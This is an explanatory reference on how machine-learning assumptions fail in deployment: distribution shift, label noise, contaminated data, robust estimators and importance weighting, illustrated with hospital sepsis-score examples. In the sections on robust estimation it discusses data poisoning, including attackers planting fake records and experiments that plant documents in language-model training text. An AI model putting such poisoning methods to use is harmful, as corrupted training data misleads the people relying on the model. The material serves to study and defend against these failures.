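# Optimistic assumptions about data and robustness in machine learning, and the deployment failures they cause

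## What designers and practitioners assume about data

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. To spot a disease or a fraudulent payment, a programmer collects past cases, records how each one turned out, and runs an algorithm to search for a rule that fits them, rather than writing the rules by hand. The program then applies the rule to new cases.

Designers invent and analyse learning algorithms, or build the datasets and tests that the field uses to judge them. They usually assume that the data are clean, that whoever supplied them was honest, and that later data will come from the same source. Practitioners train, buy, install or run a model for a real task, and often assume that it will work under conditions nobody tested. Statisticians and computer scientists have long complained about these assumptions, but it is harder to say how many deployment failures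 the assumptions explain.

### Why a test predicts anything

A hospital might want early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its records show each past patient's measurements (age, pulse, temperature, blood tests) and whether the patient developed sepsis. In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, the measurements are the inputs and the outcome is the label. An algorithm uses part of the records, the training set, to select from a large family of candidate formulas one that matches inputs to labels well. The selected formula, called the model, computes a risk score for each new patient, and a nurse gets an alarm if the score is above a threshold that the hospital chooses.

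A model's good fit to its training set is little evidence that it will predict well for new patients. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the extreme case of a model that copies the outcome of the most similar patient on file. This model never errs on its training records, because the record most similar to each patient's is that same record, but it usually errs on new patients. The hospital therefore keeps some records out of training, as a test set, and counts the model's errors on them.

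Why should errors on 2,000 held-back patients tell anyone about next year's? The algorithm never used the held-back records. Swapping one of them for a future patient from the same source would therefore leave the model as it is and, on average, leave its error rate as it is too. Seldin turns this into a guarantee. If L is the true error rate, L̂ the error rate on n test patients, and δ the chance of bad luck one is willing to run, then with probability at least 1 − δ

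L ≤ L̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 2,000 test patients and δ set to 5%, the margin is 2.7 percentage points. The formula uses no information about medicine or how the model works internally.

This margin holds only if the hospital chose the model before looking at the test set. If staff try 1,000 variants on the same test patients and keep the best, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1,000/δ) and the margin grows to 5 points. The same selection happens when many research groups run their algorithms on one public dataset and publish the best results. Seldin considers many popular public datasets heavily overfitted, meaning that part of the winning models' scores comes from quirks of those particular examples.

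Everything above assumes that the data come "from the same source". Formally, this is the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that all examples, in training and in use, are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. A distribution is the long-run frequency of every combination of inputs and label. Independence fails if one patient with five admissions fills five rows of the data, because those rows carry less information than rows from five different patients. The measured error may then approach the true error more slowly than the formula implies, or never reach it. The examples are not identically distributed if next year's patients, or another hospital's, differ from those on file. In that case, Seldin writes, the estimates "clearly do not represent the quantity we are interested in".

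*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the same-distribution condition as a contract that deployment often breaks. When a model moves to a new hospital, its error rate can change by an amount that cannot be measured with data from the old hospital alone. Pretraining on many sources often helps large models, but the cases they meet in use still do not exactly match the mixture they trained on.

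There is still a good argument for the assumption. Nickel (2024) points out in *No Free Delivery Service* that developers infer the error rate in use from a test rather than measuring it. If they actively sampled the test cases from the population of interest, the inference is sound without any assumptions about the model. Nickel credits this great convenience with much of the field's progress. But nobody can check the sampling assumption by running the same test again, because the test presupposes it. And developers of large systems now mostly collect data passively, taking what people happened to publish on the internet or users' ratings of items that a recommender system had already picked for them.

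### The assumptions and the beliefs that match them

A sepsis score depends on other assumptions besides the i.i.d. one. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) mentions another that is typical of theoretical work, that a true labelling rule exists for the data. The table lists designers' usual assumptions, the belief a hospital might hold in each case, and the failure that follows when the assumption is false. The beliefs in the middle column are reconstructions, in words a buyer could plausibly use. Surveys and interviews would be needed to find out whether practitioners hold them.

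| What the designer assumes | What the practitioner believes | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are correct | Our records show who had sepsis | Staff failed to code some cases, and the model learns the coding habits along with the disease |
| The data contain no outliers | The odd typing error will wash out | A few absurd laboratory values pull the formula, and every patient's score moves |
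| Later data come from the same distribution | The vendor's accuracy figure will hold here | The hospital gets more false alarms or more missed cases than the brochure led it to expect |
| Nobody tampers with the data | Nobody would bother to attack a hospital score | Someone who gains from a high score enters values that produce one, or plants false records before training |
| The model has no effect on its own data | We can retrain on last year's records | Doctors treated the flagged patients early, few of them fell ill, and the new model rates their warning signs as harmless |
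| The target measures what matters | An alarm tells us something we did not know | The label marks the moment a doctor wrote down "sepsis", so the model does best on patients whose doctor already suspects it |

Wrong labels and a badly chosen target are harder to catch than a change in population, because the test set usually has the same fault as the training set. A model that has learned the coding habits of one hospital, for example, will score very well on test records from the same coders. When the population changes, the original test results were still valid for the population tested.

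A model can affect its own data even when no one makes a mistake. Seldin gives the example of a system that predicts congestion on a network link. If operators use the predictions to reroute traffic, the predictions stop being true and the guarantees no longer apply.

### Whose error it is

Designers often state the i.i.d. assumption openly. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on Gaussian processes and feature learning, defends it as reasonable. Pictures of toads in a collection of cats and dogs would break the assumption because they come from a different distribution, and repeated samples would break it too. The notes' remedy is to use clean, well-curated data, and they point out that practitioners spend a significant part of their time on curation. This position is sound because the claim is conditional, and a theorem that assumes i.i.d. data remains true even when real data violate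 the assumption. Seldin also devotes a section of his book to the ways in which the assumption fails.

A hospital makes a separate error if it installs the score and relies on the conclusion without asking whether the condition holds on its own wards. This is true even if every designer is scrupulous.

Designers go wrong when they forget that held-out accuracy predicts performance in deployment only if the training and deployment data have the same distribution. Some report held-out accuracy as though it were a property of the model alone. Others rank methods by small differences on a fixed dataset, a practice the statistician David Hand criticized in classifier research in 2006. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, call held-out accuracy insufficient for systems meant for the real world, where the training and deployment distributions often differ.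 They suggest also testing a chatbot on misspellings, grammatical variation and dialects. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, write that system developers often assume run-time data will have the same distribution too, which is known as the closed-world assumption. Both papers present these claims as common knowledge and give no figures, so "often" is still weak evidence of how common the problem is.

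In *Algorithmic Robustness*, Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) cite social-science findings that human operators often place inappropriate trust in automated systems. They add that operators can find it extremely difficult to predict which changes will hurt performance. The second point seems more important, because a conscientious buyer may be willing to check the conditions where a system will be used but have no idea which ones matter. The designer could list the conditions that matter, but has probably never seen the place where the system will be used, such as a hospital ward.

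### AUROC and PPV

Vendors and researchers describe a risk score with a few standard figures, and the figures respond differently when data change.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two patients with sepsis have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though every stated risk is now wrong by a factor of two.

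Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of a model's alarms that are correct. If 170 alarms go off and 80 of those patients have sepsis, the PPV is 80/170, or 47%. PPV depends on the alarm threshold and on how common sepsis is, so the same model can have a different PPV at another hospital.

### Three ways for data to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. Researchers usually classify it by which part of the distribution changes. Here, X denotes the inputs and Y the outcome.

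- Covariate shift: the inputs P(X) change, and the risk for a given set of inputs, P(Y|X), does not. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the case of a model that trained on younger patients and then meets older ones.
- Label shift: the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but it looks the same when it occurs, so P(X|Y) does not. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes prevention that makes infection rarer while the clinical picture of an infected patient stays as it was.
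- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes, so the same measurements now mean a different risk. In cancer prognosis, *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) attributes this to differing standards of care between centres, or to factors such as genomic alterations that the dataset does not record.

A simplified version of the sepsis score shows what each does. The model uses only a patient's blood lactate and raises an alarm whenever the level is high. Hospital A supplied the training data. The figures below are invented, for 1,000 patients at each hospital.

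| Hospital | Patients with high lactate | Sepsis among them | Sepsis among the rest | False alarms plus missed cases | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no shift | 170 | 80 | 20 | 110 | 47% | 0.85 |
| B, covariate shift | 340 | 160 | 16 | 196 | 47% | 0.85 |
| C, label shift | 114 | 16 | 4 | 102 | 14% | 0.85 |
| D, concept shift | 170 | 34 | 20 | 156 | 20% | 0.74 |

The rule's risk estimates are as correct at B as at A, and high lactate still means a 47% risk. Yet errors nearly double, because B has more of the patients for whom the rule's prediction is uncertain. At C, total errors fall slightly, but six in seven alarms are false, which can teach nurses to ignore them. A buyer who monitored only the AUROC would notice a problem only at D.

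Real shifts are rarely of only one kind. Butler and colleagues say that joint shifts, in which several parts of the distribution change at once, are more common than not in healthcare. Their examples include changes in how a variable is measured, as when a model trains on body-mass figures from a clinic and then receives figures that patients report themselves, and changes in what a label means. The move from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, for example, changed the clinical criteria for sepsis from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, which changed which patients carry the label. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) isolates another kind, in which the patients and the disease stay the same but the hospital changes when it takes measurements and which ones it records. In the data this looks like covariate and concept shift together.

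The vocabulary is not fully settled. Hodge and colleagues give the standard formula for label shift, but their example is a new class of object, which is a more drastic change than a known disease becoming rarer.

### Internal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the same source as its training data, while external validation uses data from another place or time. For the lactate rule, a test on A's held-out patients is internal, and a test at B, or at A two years later, is external. Internal validation catches a model that has merely memorised its training records, but it cannot catch any of the shifts in the table.

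External validation can show whether a model works at the site where it is tested, but a good result there does not establish that the model will work elsewhere. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* therefore separates the developer's problem of building a model that holds up across many outside groups of patients from the end user's problem of choosing an available model that suits one particular group.

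As an easy intermediate step, Seldin suggests training on earlier records and validating on later ones when the data are ordered in time. Theory allows any random split, but splitting by time can be better, and it gives the hospital at least an estimate of how fast its own data drift.

### Robust to what

Robustness is how well performance holds up when a stated assumption about the data is broken. Much confusion comes from not saying which assumption is meant. Jensen and colleagues treat robustness as relative and a matter of degree, and tie it to changes in the task or the environment. They exclude changes that an adversary designs, which they say are usually discussed as "security" or "resilience". *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes robustness to adversarial examples (inputs that someone has carefully altered to cause an error) and robustness to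 distribution shift as different notions of robustness.

Robustness to corrupted entries should be distinguished from robustness to a change in population, because any guarantee of robustness covers only a particular set of departures from the ideal data. The typical age of patients on a hospital ward is a simple example. If the mean age is 60 and a faulty form overwrites one entry in ten with 999, the mean jumps to about 154, while the median barely moves. But if the hospital's catchment area changes and its patients are now ten years older, the median of the old records is wrong by ten years, and so is the mean. The median's resistance to bad entries doesn't help here, because the old entries are correct but describe a different population.

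Protecting a model against one problem can increase its exposure to another. A hospital that retrains its scoring model every month will track a changing population more closely, but each retraining also gives an attacker another chance to insert false records. A single method may still help with several problems, but someone has to show that it helps with each one. Calling a model "robust" without saying what it is robust to is nearly meaningless.

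### When a broken assumption counts as the cause

Deployed models fail for many reasons, including nurses ignoring alarms and the model being weak to begin with. Since nearly every deployment violates the i.i.d. assumption somewhere, it is easy to blame a broken assumption for any failure. This reference therefore attributes a failure to an assumption only if the assumption can be identified, it was false in deployment, and correcting the fault restored performance or there is good evidence that it would have. This test is the reference's own.

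A fictional case from Butler and colleagues shows why the recovery condition matters most. A sepsis model performs well at the hospital where it was developed but poorly at a second hospital, because the two use different monitoring equipment and the same patient would get different readings at each. Investigators find that the input distributions differ and make the obvious diagnosis, covariate shift. They apply the standard correction, importance weighting, which gives more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones, but performance does not significantly improve. The right solution is to calibrate the measurements. The investigators' first diagnosis identified an assumption that had failed, but it was wrong about the cause of the poor performance.

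Retraining on local data corrects label errors, shifts in the data and faulty equipment readings all at once, so if a model recovers afterward, we know that something about the data was at fault but not which problem caused the failure. A correction that targets a single problem gives better evidence of the cause. For many failures nobody tried any correction, so the claim that a data problem caused them rests on a reconstruction of what would have happened without it.

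Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this test. A proof can establish how much damage a violated assumption can or must do, but not how often the assumption is violated. Reviews of published research count how often designers make an assumption or mishandle a test, though many published models never reach a user. Surveys and interviews record what practitioners say they believe, but people may not report their own habits accurately. Experiments offer the cleanest evidence of cause because the experimenter changes only one property of the data, though that change may not resemble anything that happens outside the laboratory. Studies of systems in use, such as the outside evaluations of the sepsis model that the American records company Epic supplies to hospitals, measure losses that actually occurred, but several things have usually changed at once. Investigators of a single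 failure can sometimes trace it step by step to one wrong assumption. Collections of incidents include only the failures that somebody noticed and reported, so they cannot be used to calculate how often failures occur.

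## What proofs show when training data contain errors or planted examples

In 1960 the statistician John Tukey compared two measures of how widely a set of readings varies. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the centre, and the mean deviation is the average distance. If the readings follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the standard deviation is more precise. *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014) puts the mean deviation's efficiency at 88%, which means that a standard deviation from 88 readings is as precise as a mean deviation from 100. Tukey then let a small share of the readings come from a normal distribution three times as wide. The mean deviation became the more precise measure before that share reached 1%, which surprised most statisticians of the day. The formulas in Gerstenberger and Vogel's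 paper put the crossover at about 0.18%. At 1%, the standard deviation needs roughly 44% more readings to be as precise as the mean deviation.

Nobody would notice this contamination by looking at the data, because about two-thirds of the stray readings fall within three standard deviations of the centre, where nearly all the good ones also lie. The contamination in Tukey's example is not deliberate, and he thought a factor of three sensible for practical work. His calculation establishes that a method can be better than another under the designer's assumption but lose that advantage when the assumption is wrong for two readings in a thousand. It does not establish how many real datasets contain such readings.

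Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), built a general theory of estimation from contaminated data. The model that now carries his name is

P = (1 − ε)F + εH

Here F is the distribution of interest, ε is the share of contamination, and H is the distribution of the bad readings. Tukey used a wide bell curve for H, but Huber's model allows any distribution, so a guarantee for this model covers typing errors, broken sensors and planted records. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of an approximately valid statistical model. Huber's estimators are compromises between the mean and the median. They average the readings near the centre and limit the influence of distant ones.

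### One bad reading in a hundred

Suppose a laboratory value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault sets 1% of the readings to 100. The mean of the contaminated data is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is one standard deviation too high. The median moves only to 0.013. Because the bad readings all lie at the top, it is the point with 0.5/0.99, or 50.5%, of the good readings below it. If the fault wrote 1,000,000 instead of 100, the mean would rise to 10,000 but the median would stay at 0.013. For a fraction ε of such bad readings, the median is Φ⁻¹(0.5/(1 − ε)), where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the bell curve with a given fraction of values below it. *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation* (2015) also uses this expression in its proofs.

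The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far off. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single large enough reading can move it any distance. The median has a breakdown point of one half, because it stays within the range of the good readings as long as they are in the majority. But the breakdown point is a crude measure. With 40% of the readings bad and all on one side, the median has not broken down, but it is off by nearly one standard deviation.

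The mean has a sound statistical basis. Maximum likelihood, the standard method in statistics, picks the model that makes the observed data most probable. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, point out that for normal data with a known spread, this method gives exactly the mean. The resulting estimate is very accurate if the data fit that assumption, but can be arbitrarily far off if they do not.

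The margin of error on a test result shrinks as the test set grows, but contamination leaves an error that no amount of data removes. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives a short proof. The proof uses two bell curves with slightly different means. An opponent can add different bad readings to each so that the two mixtures are identical, and then no method can tell which curve was the real one. With 10% contamination, this is possible for means up to 0.28 standard deviations apart, so any method must be off by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases. The median's worst error at 10% contamination is also 0.14, so no method has a smaller worst-case error when each data point is a single normally distributed measurement.

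That result depends on the good data following a bell curve. If the designer assumes only a limit on their variance, the unavoidable error grows from the order of ε to the order of √ε. With 1% contamination, ignoring constants, the error rises from a hundredth to a tenth of a standard deviation. Diakonikolas and Kane show that with no assumption about the good data, an opponent can make the mean impossible to estimate.

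### Ten thousand measurements per patient

Genetic datasets can hold thousands of measurements for each patient. Let there be 10,000, each independent of the others with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical good record then lies at a distance of about 100 from the true mean, because the distance is the square root of a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1. Now suppose that 10% of the records are fakes with the value 1 for every measurement. Each fake lies at a distance of exactly 100, like everyone else. Its individual entries are unremarkable too, since about one real patient in six exceeds 1 on any given measurement. (An opponent who worried that identical records would look odd could add a little noise.)

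The fakes move the mean by 0.1 in each of the 10,000 measurements, so the mean as a whole is off by 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. Taking the median of each measurement separately is worse, because each median moves by 0.14 and the whole estimate is off by 14. In general, the error of this coordinate-wise median can grow as ε√d, where d is the number of measurements, as Vepakomma also derives in *Robustness in train and test time*. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the records, has the same weakness.

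Tukey proposed a median that works in many dimensions. It is a point with about half the records on each side of it in every direction, and for normal data its error stays on the order of ε however large d is. But computing it is NP-hard in general, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in d. Statisticians therefore had no method that was both robust and fast enough to use when d was large.

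All of this damage requires the bad records to shift the estimate in a similar direction. If the fakes lay at the same distance but in random directions, their effects would mostly cancel, and the plain mean would still be accurate. Independent typing errors tend to behave this way. An attacker would choose records that shift the estimate in the same direction, and a badly calibrated machine that adds the same amount to every sample has this effect by accident. A worst-case proof is therefore closer to a prediction of the actual damage when someone picks the bad records on purpose, and gives only an upper bound for accidental errors. Proofs don't establish how often a dataset is 10% fake, or whether an attacker could get that many records in. Experiments, including those that plant documents in the training text of language models, are better for showing what an attacker can do with a small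 share of the data.

### The filtering algorithm

Diakonikolas and colleagues found a way to remove the dependence on d in a reasonable running time. They try to identify only the bad records that matter for the mean; identifying all of them may be impossible. Suppose a share ε of bad records moves the mean by δ in some direction. On average those records must lie about δ/ε out in that direction, so they add at least about ε(δ/ε)², or δ²/ε, to the variance along it. In the example above, δ is 10 and ε is 0.1, so the fakes add at least about 1,000 to the variance in a direction where clean data would have a variance of 1. Each fake looks ordinary by itself, but together they stretch the data along one line, which a routine matrix calculation finds.

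The algorithm goes as follows.

1. Discard any record that lies absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean of the remaining records and their covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.
3. Find the direction in which the variance departs most from 1.
4. If the departure is no more than a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and report the mean.
5. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the mean along that direction, and find a cut-off beyond which there are several times more records than a bell curve allows. Such a cut-off must exist, or the variance could not be so large.
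6. Delete every record beyond the cut-off and return to step 2.

The procedure also deletes any good records beyond the cut-off. The proof shows that each pass deletes more bad records than good ones, so the dataset gets steadily cleaner and the procedure ends. The example needs only one pass, because along the diagonal the good records lie within a few units of 0 and the fakes all lie at 100.

The final error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε), regardless of the number of measurements. For 10% contamination, that expression is 0.15 before the constant, compared with 14 for the coordinate-wise median. The bound holds even if an opponent inspects the clean sample before choosing which good records to replace, which Huber's model does not allow.

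The guarantee still requires a strong i.i.d. assumption about the good records, which must be independent draws from a normal distribution whose covariance the designer already knows. The proof relies on four conditions: no good record lies too far from the true mean, their average is close to that mean, their covariance is close to the assumed one, and in every direction the share of them beyond any cut-off is close to the share under a normal distribution. A random sample satisfies all four with high probability if its size is of the order of d/ε². For 10,000 measurements per record (d) and 10% contamination (ε), that is a million records, before logarithmic factors. If the covariance is also unknown, d² replaces d and the requirement rises to ten billion records.

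Hospital records are unlikely to meet these conditions. A rare inherited disease might shift hundreds of measurements in the same direction. Records of patients with the disease would then stretch the data along one line, just as the fakes do, and the filter could delete their records. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) describes another problem case, in which the bad records form several clusters and the filter may remove many good records along with them.

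The same group's follow-up, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), reports that the original method needed far too many samples to be practical, and that its thresholds were so cautious that a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases. The group then proved that fewer samples and weaker assumptions suffice, and made the method work in hundreds of dimensions. On genetic data, the method recovered a map of Europe that outliers had spoiled.

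Lai, Rao and Vempala published a different method at the same time. After removing extreme outliers, they find the half of the directions in which the data vary least. Bad records cannot have moved the mean far in those directions without raising the variance, so the ordinary mean is safe to use. They then repeat the procedure on the other half. For normal data, their error has an extra factor of √log d. With 10,000 measurements per record, this factor is about 3, while √d would be 100. Their guarantees also cover more general distributions.

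Steinhardt (2018), in *Robust learning*, identifies resilience as the property of the good data that makes recovery possible. A set of records is resilient if deleting any small share of it barely moves its mean. If the good records are resilient, any other large resilient set found in the contaminated data shares most of its records with them. The mean of the shared records must be close to the mean of each set, so the set that was found has nearly the right mean, even if some of its records are bad. This argument doesn't assume the data follow a bell curve, but it doesn't give a quick way to find the set. Steinhardt's algorithms for finding it quickly require limits on certain moments of the data, such as the variance.

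These results apply to more than averages of laboratory values. Many learning algorithms improve a model in small steps, and each step depends on an average over the training records. Diakonikolas and Kane explain how to replace that average with a robust estimate, which extends the guarantees to regression and other kinds of supervised learning.

### Wrong labels

A record can have perfectly good measurements and the wrong outcome. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, works out what happens when a share δ of each class carries the label of the other. Let p(1) be the true probability that a patient with given measurements has a disease, and p(2) the probability that the patient does not. The probabilities that appear in the faulty records are

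p\*(1) = (1 − δ)p(1) + δp(2)

p\*(2) = (1 − δ)p(2) + δp(1)

Write r for the true odds p(1)/p(2) and r\* for the apparent odds p\*(1)/p\*(2). Dividing the first line by the second, and then top and bottom by (1 − δ)p(2), gives

r\* = (r + e)/(er + 1), where e = δ/(1 − δ)

The errors pull all odds toward 1. With 5% of labels wrong, e is 0.0526 and the formula gives these values:

| True odds | Apparent odds |
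|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.6 |
| 21 | 10 |
| 100 | 16 |

Suppose a doctor wants to start a risky treatment only when the disease is at least ten times as likely as not. The doctor should then treat patients whose apparent odds are at least 6.6. A doctor who does not suspect the errors keeps the threshold at 10, and so treats only patients whose true odds exceed 21. The apparent odds never reach 19, so a doctor using a threshold of 20 would treat nobody.

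Missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm, so a sepsis alarm has a low threshold. This makes the error go in the opposite direction, and the alarm goes off at too low a risk. If a hospital wants an alarm at odds of 0.1, a risk of about 9%, the alarm will go off at a true risk of about 4.5%. The test set won't reveal the problem if its labels contain the same errors.

Hand's derivation assumes that labels are wrong in both directions at the same rate for every kind of patient. If staff miss 5% of sepsis cases and never record one that didn't occur, every apparent risk is 95% of the true risk, which would hardly matter for an alarm. The formula also takes the error rate δ as given, so δ has to come from reviews that recheck the labels of existing datasets.

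In Hand's formula, the errors do no harm when the threshold is 1 and the rule picks the more likely class, because odds above 1 stay above 1. Hand adds that shrunken odds make the boundary between the classes harder to estimate in practice, and he recommends simpler models for that reason.

### Boosting with flipped labels

The reassuring result for a threshold of 1 assumes that the model can reproduce the apparent odds for every kind of patient. Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that boosting can fail badly when the model cannot do this. Boosting is a family of algorithms that combine many weak rules into a weighted vote. The vote gives each patient a score, and a positive score means "ill". The algorithm chooses the weights that minimise a total penalty, to which confident correct answers add little and confident mistakes add a lot. In the best-known versions, AdaBoost and LogitBoost, the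 penalty is convex, so the penalty for a mistake grows at least in proportion to the model's confidence.

*The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates the theorem as covering every convex penalty of this type and every rate of random label flips between 0 and 1/2. For each combination, there is a dataset that some weighted vote classifies perfectly, but minimising the penalty on that dataset with flipped labels produces a classifier no more accurate than a coin toss.

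In a small invented example, ill patients form four equally large groups, and healthy patients form four matching groups with the signs of all measurements reversed. Each patient's score is a weighted sum of two measurements. Someone flips 10% of the labels in every group, and the algorithm chooses the weights that minimise LogitBoost's logistic penalty.

| Ill patients | First measurement | Second measurement | Score after training |
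|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Group B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Groups C and D | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.16 |

The rule "ill if the first measurement is positive" is right for everyone. But in every ill group the apparent odds are now 9 to 1, for which the ideal score is the logarithm of 9, or 2.2. The first weight stays close to that value because a larger one would add too much loss from the flipped patients in group A. The first measurement then adds only about 0.02 to the scores of the other groups. Raising the second weight helps group B five times as fast as it hurts C or D, so the algorithm raises it until C and D are misclassified, which gives half of all patients the wrong answer. With clean labels, nothing would limit the first weight, and the same algorithm would classify everyone correctly.

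Researchers have often overstated the theorem. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects citations of it, including a claim that any method with a convex penalty is "inherently ill-suited to random label noise". That claim is too broad, because in the example a more flexible formula that could score each group separately would assign 2.2 to every ill group and make no errors, even with the same convex penalty and flipped labels. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) had already warned that it was unclear whether the penalty, the algorithm or the combination was at fault. The example suggests that the limited form of the model also matters.

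The theorem guarantees that a bad dataset exists for each penalty, and a hospital's data may look nothing like it. But AdaBoost does have trouble with flipped labels in practice, a sensitivity that *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) calls well documented. The paper adds that researchers believe LogitBoost is less sensitive, but that it still fails when many labels are wrong. The paper's experiments favour BrownBoost, whose penalty is not convex and levels off for patients far on the wrong side. Those patients therefore have limited influence on the model, much as an extreme reading has limited influence on a median. However, BrownBoost requires the user to set extra parameters, and the paper offers only a heuristic for choosing them.

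## What proofs show when deployment data differ from training data

Even if a filter removes every fake record, the model is still trained on the old hospital's patients. Theorists call the setting that supplied the training data the source and the setting where the model will be deployed the target. They usually assume that the designer has labelled records from the source but only unlabelled records from the target, which contain patients' measurements but not their outcomes. What the designer can prove then depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

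### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Suppose 90% of hospital A's patients are under 65, while hospital B's patients are half younger and half older. Patients with the same measurements have the same risk at both. Write p(x) for the share of A's patients with measurements x, q(x) for the share at B, and ℓ(x) for the model's average error on such patients. Covariate shift leaves ℓ(x) unchanged, so the error at B is

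Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over A's patients, with each patient weighted by q(x)/p(x). *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proposed training with these importance weights. In the example, each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each older patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

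Uneven weights waste data. If single records have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², while a plain average of m records has variance σ²/m. The weighted sample is therefore worth only (Σw)²/Σw² unweighted records, a number that statisticians call the effective sample size. For 1,000 records from A and a target that is half older patients, it falls quickly as older patients become rarer at A:

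| Older patients among A's 1,000 | Weight of a younger patient | Weight of an older patient | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 5 | 360 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 500 | 4 |

If A has no older patients at all, the weight would require division by zero, and no weighting can help.

Suppose each record has twenty independent measurements instead of age alone, and each measurement follows a bell curve whose mean is half a standard deviation higher at B. The average squared weight is then e^0.25 for each measurement and e^5, or about 148, for all twenty together, so a thousand weighted records are about as informative as seven unweighted ones. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) object for this reason that weighting requires very large samples, and they call the requirement "very unrealistic".

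The designer must also estimate the weights. Estimating p and q separately and dividing turns a small mistake about how common a rare kind of patient is into a large mistake in that patient's weight. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues call this approach naive and estimate the ratio directly in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (2007).

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, shows that weighting is unnecessary when designers fit a model by maximum likelihood and the family of candidate formulas contains the true one. The true formula then has the lowest expected penalty for every kind of patient, and therefore for every mix of patients, so weights only shrink the effective sample. Weights help when the family is too simple, as when a designer fits a straight line to a curved relation and the best line for young patients is a bad one for old patients. Designers seldom know for certain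 which case they are in.

### Label shift and the base rate

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom an alarm goes off, and specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom it stays silent. Under label shift, ill patients look as they did before and so do healthy ones, so both figures carry over to the new hospital. PPV does not. If a share π of patients is ill, Bayes' rule gives

PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

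Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 are ill, a model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 raises 120 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.60. If only 40 are ill, it raises 24 correct alarms and 96 false ones, and the PPV falls to 0.20. To get back to 0.60 with the same sensitivity, the model would have to raise false alarms for 1.7% of healthy patients instead of 10%.

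The model's predicted risks are now too high as well, but correcting them is easy. The odds of disease in the population have fallen from 1/4 to 1/24, so the hospital divides each patient's predicted odds by six. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 14%.

The hospital can even find the new base rate without recording any outcomes. The share of patients who set off an alarm is 0.60π + 0.10(1 − π), or 0.10 + 0.50π, so if the alarm rate is 12%, π must be 4%. This works only if the change is label shift. A change in the patients' ages could also bring the alarm rate to 12%, and the same formula would then give a wrong base rate.

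### Concept shift and unlabelled data

Concept shift changes P(Y|X) and can leave P(X) unchanged. Unlabelled records are draws from P(X), so two hospitals that differ only in P(Y|X) produce any given set of unlabelled records with the same probability. Software that monitors only the inputs and the scores therefore cannot detect the difference. In the lactate example, the alarm goes off equally often at hospitals A and D, but 47% of the alarms are correct at A and 20% at D.

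*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives a pair of examples in which this ignorance does as much harm as possible. In round numbers, the source patients' measurements are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those below 70 or above 90 are ill, and the rest are healthy. The designer may use only rules of the form "ill if below a cut-off". The best cut-off is 70, which misclassifies 10% of source patients. All target patients have measurements above 90.

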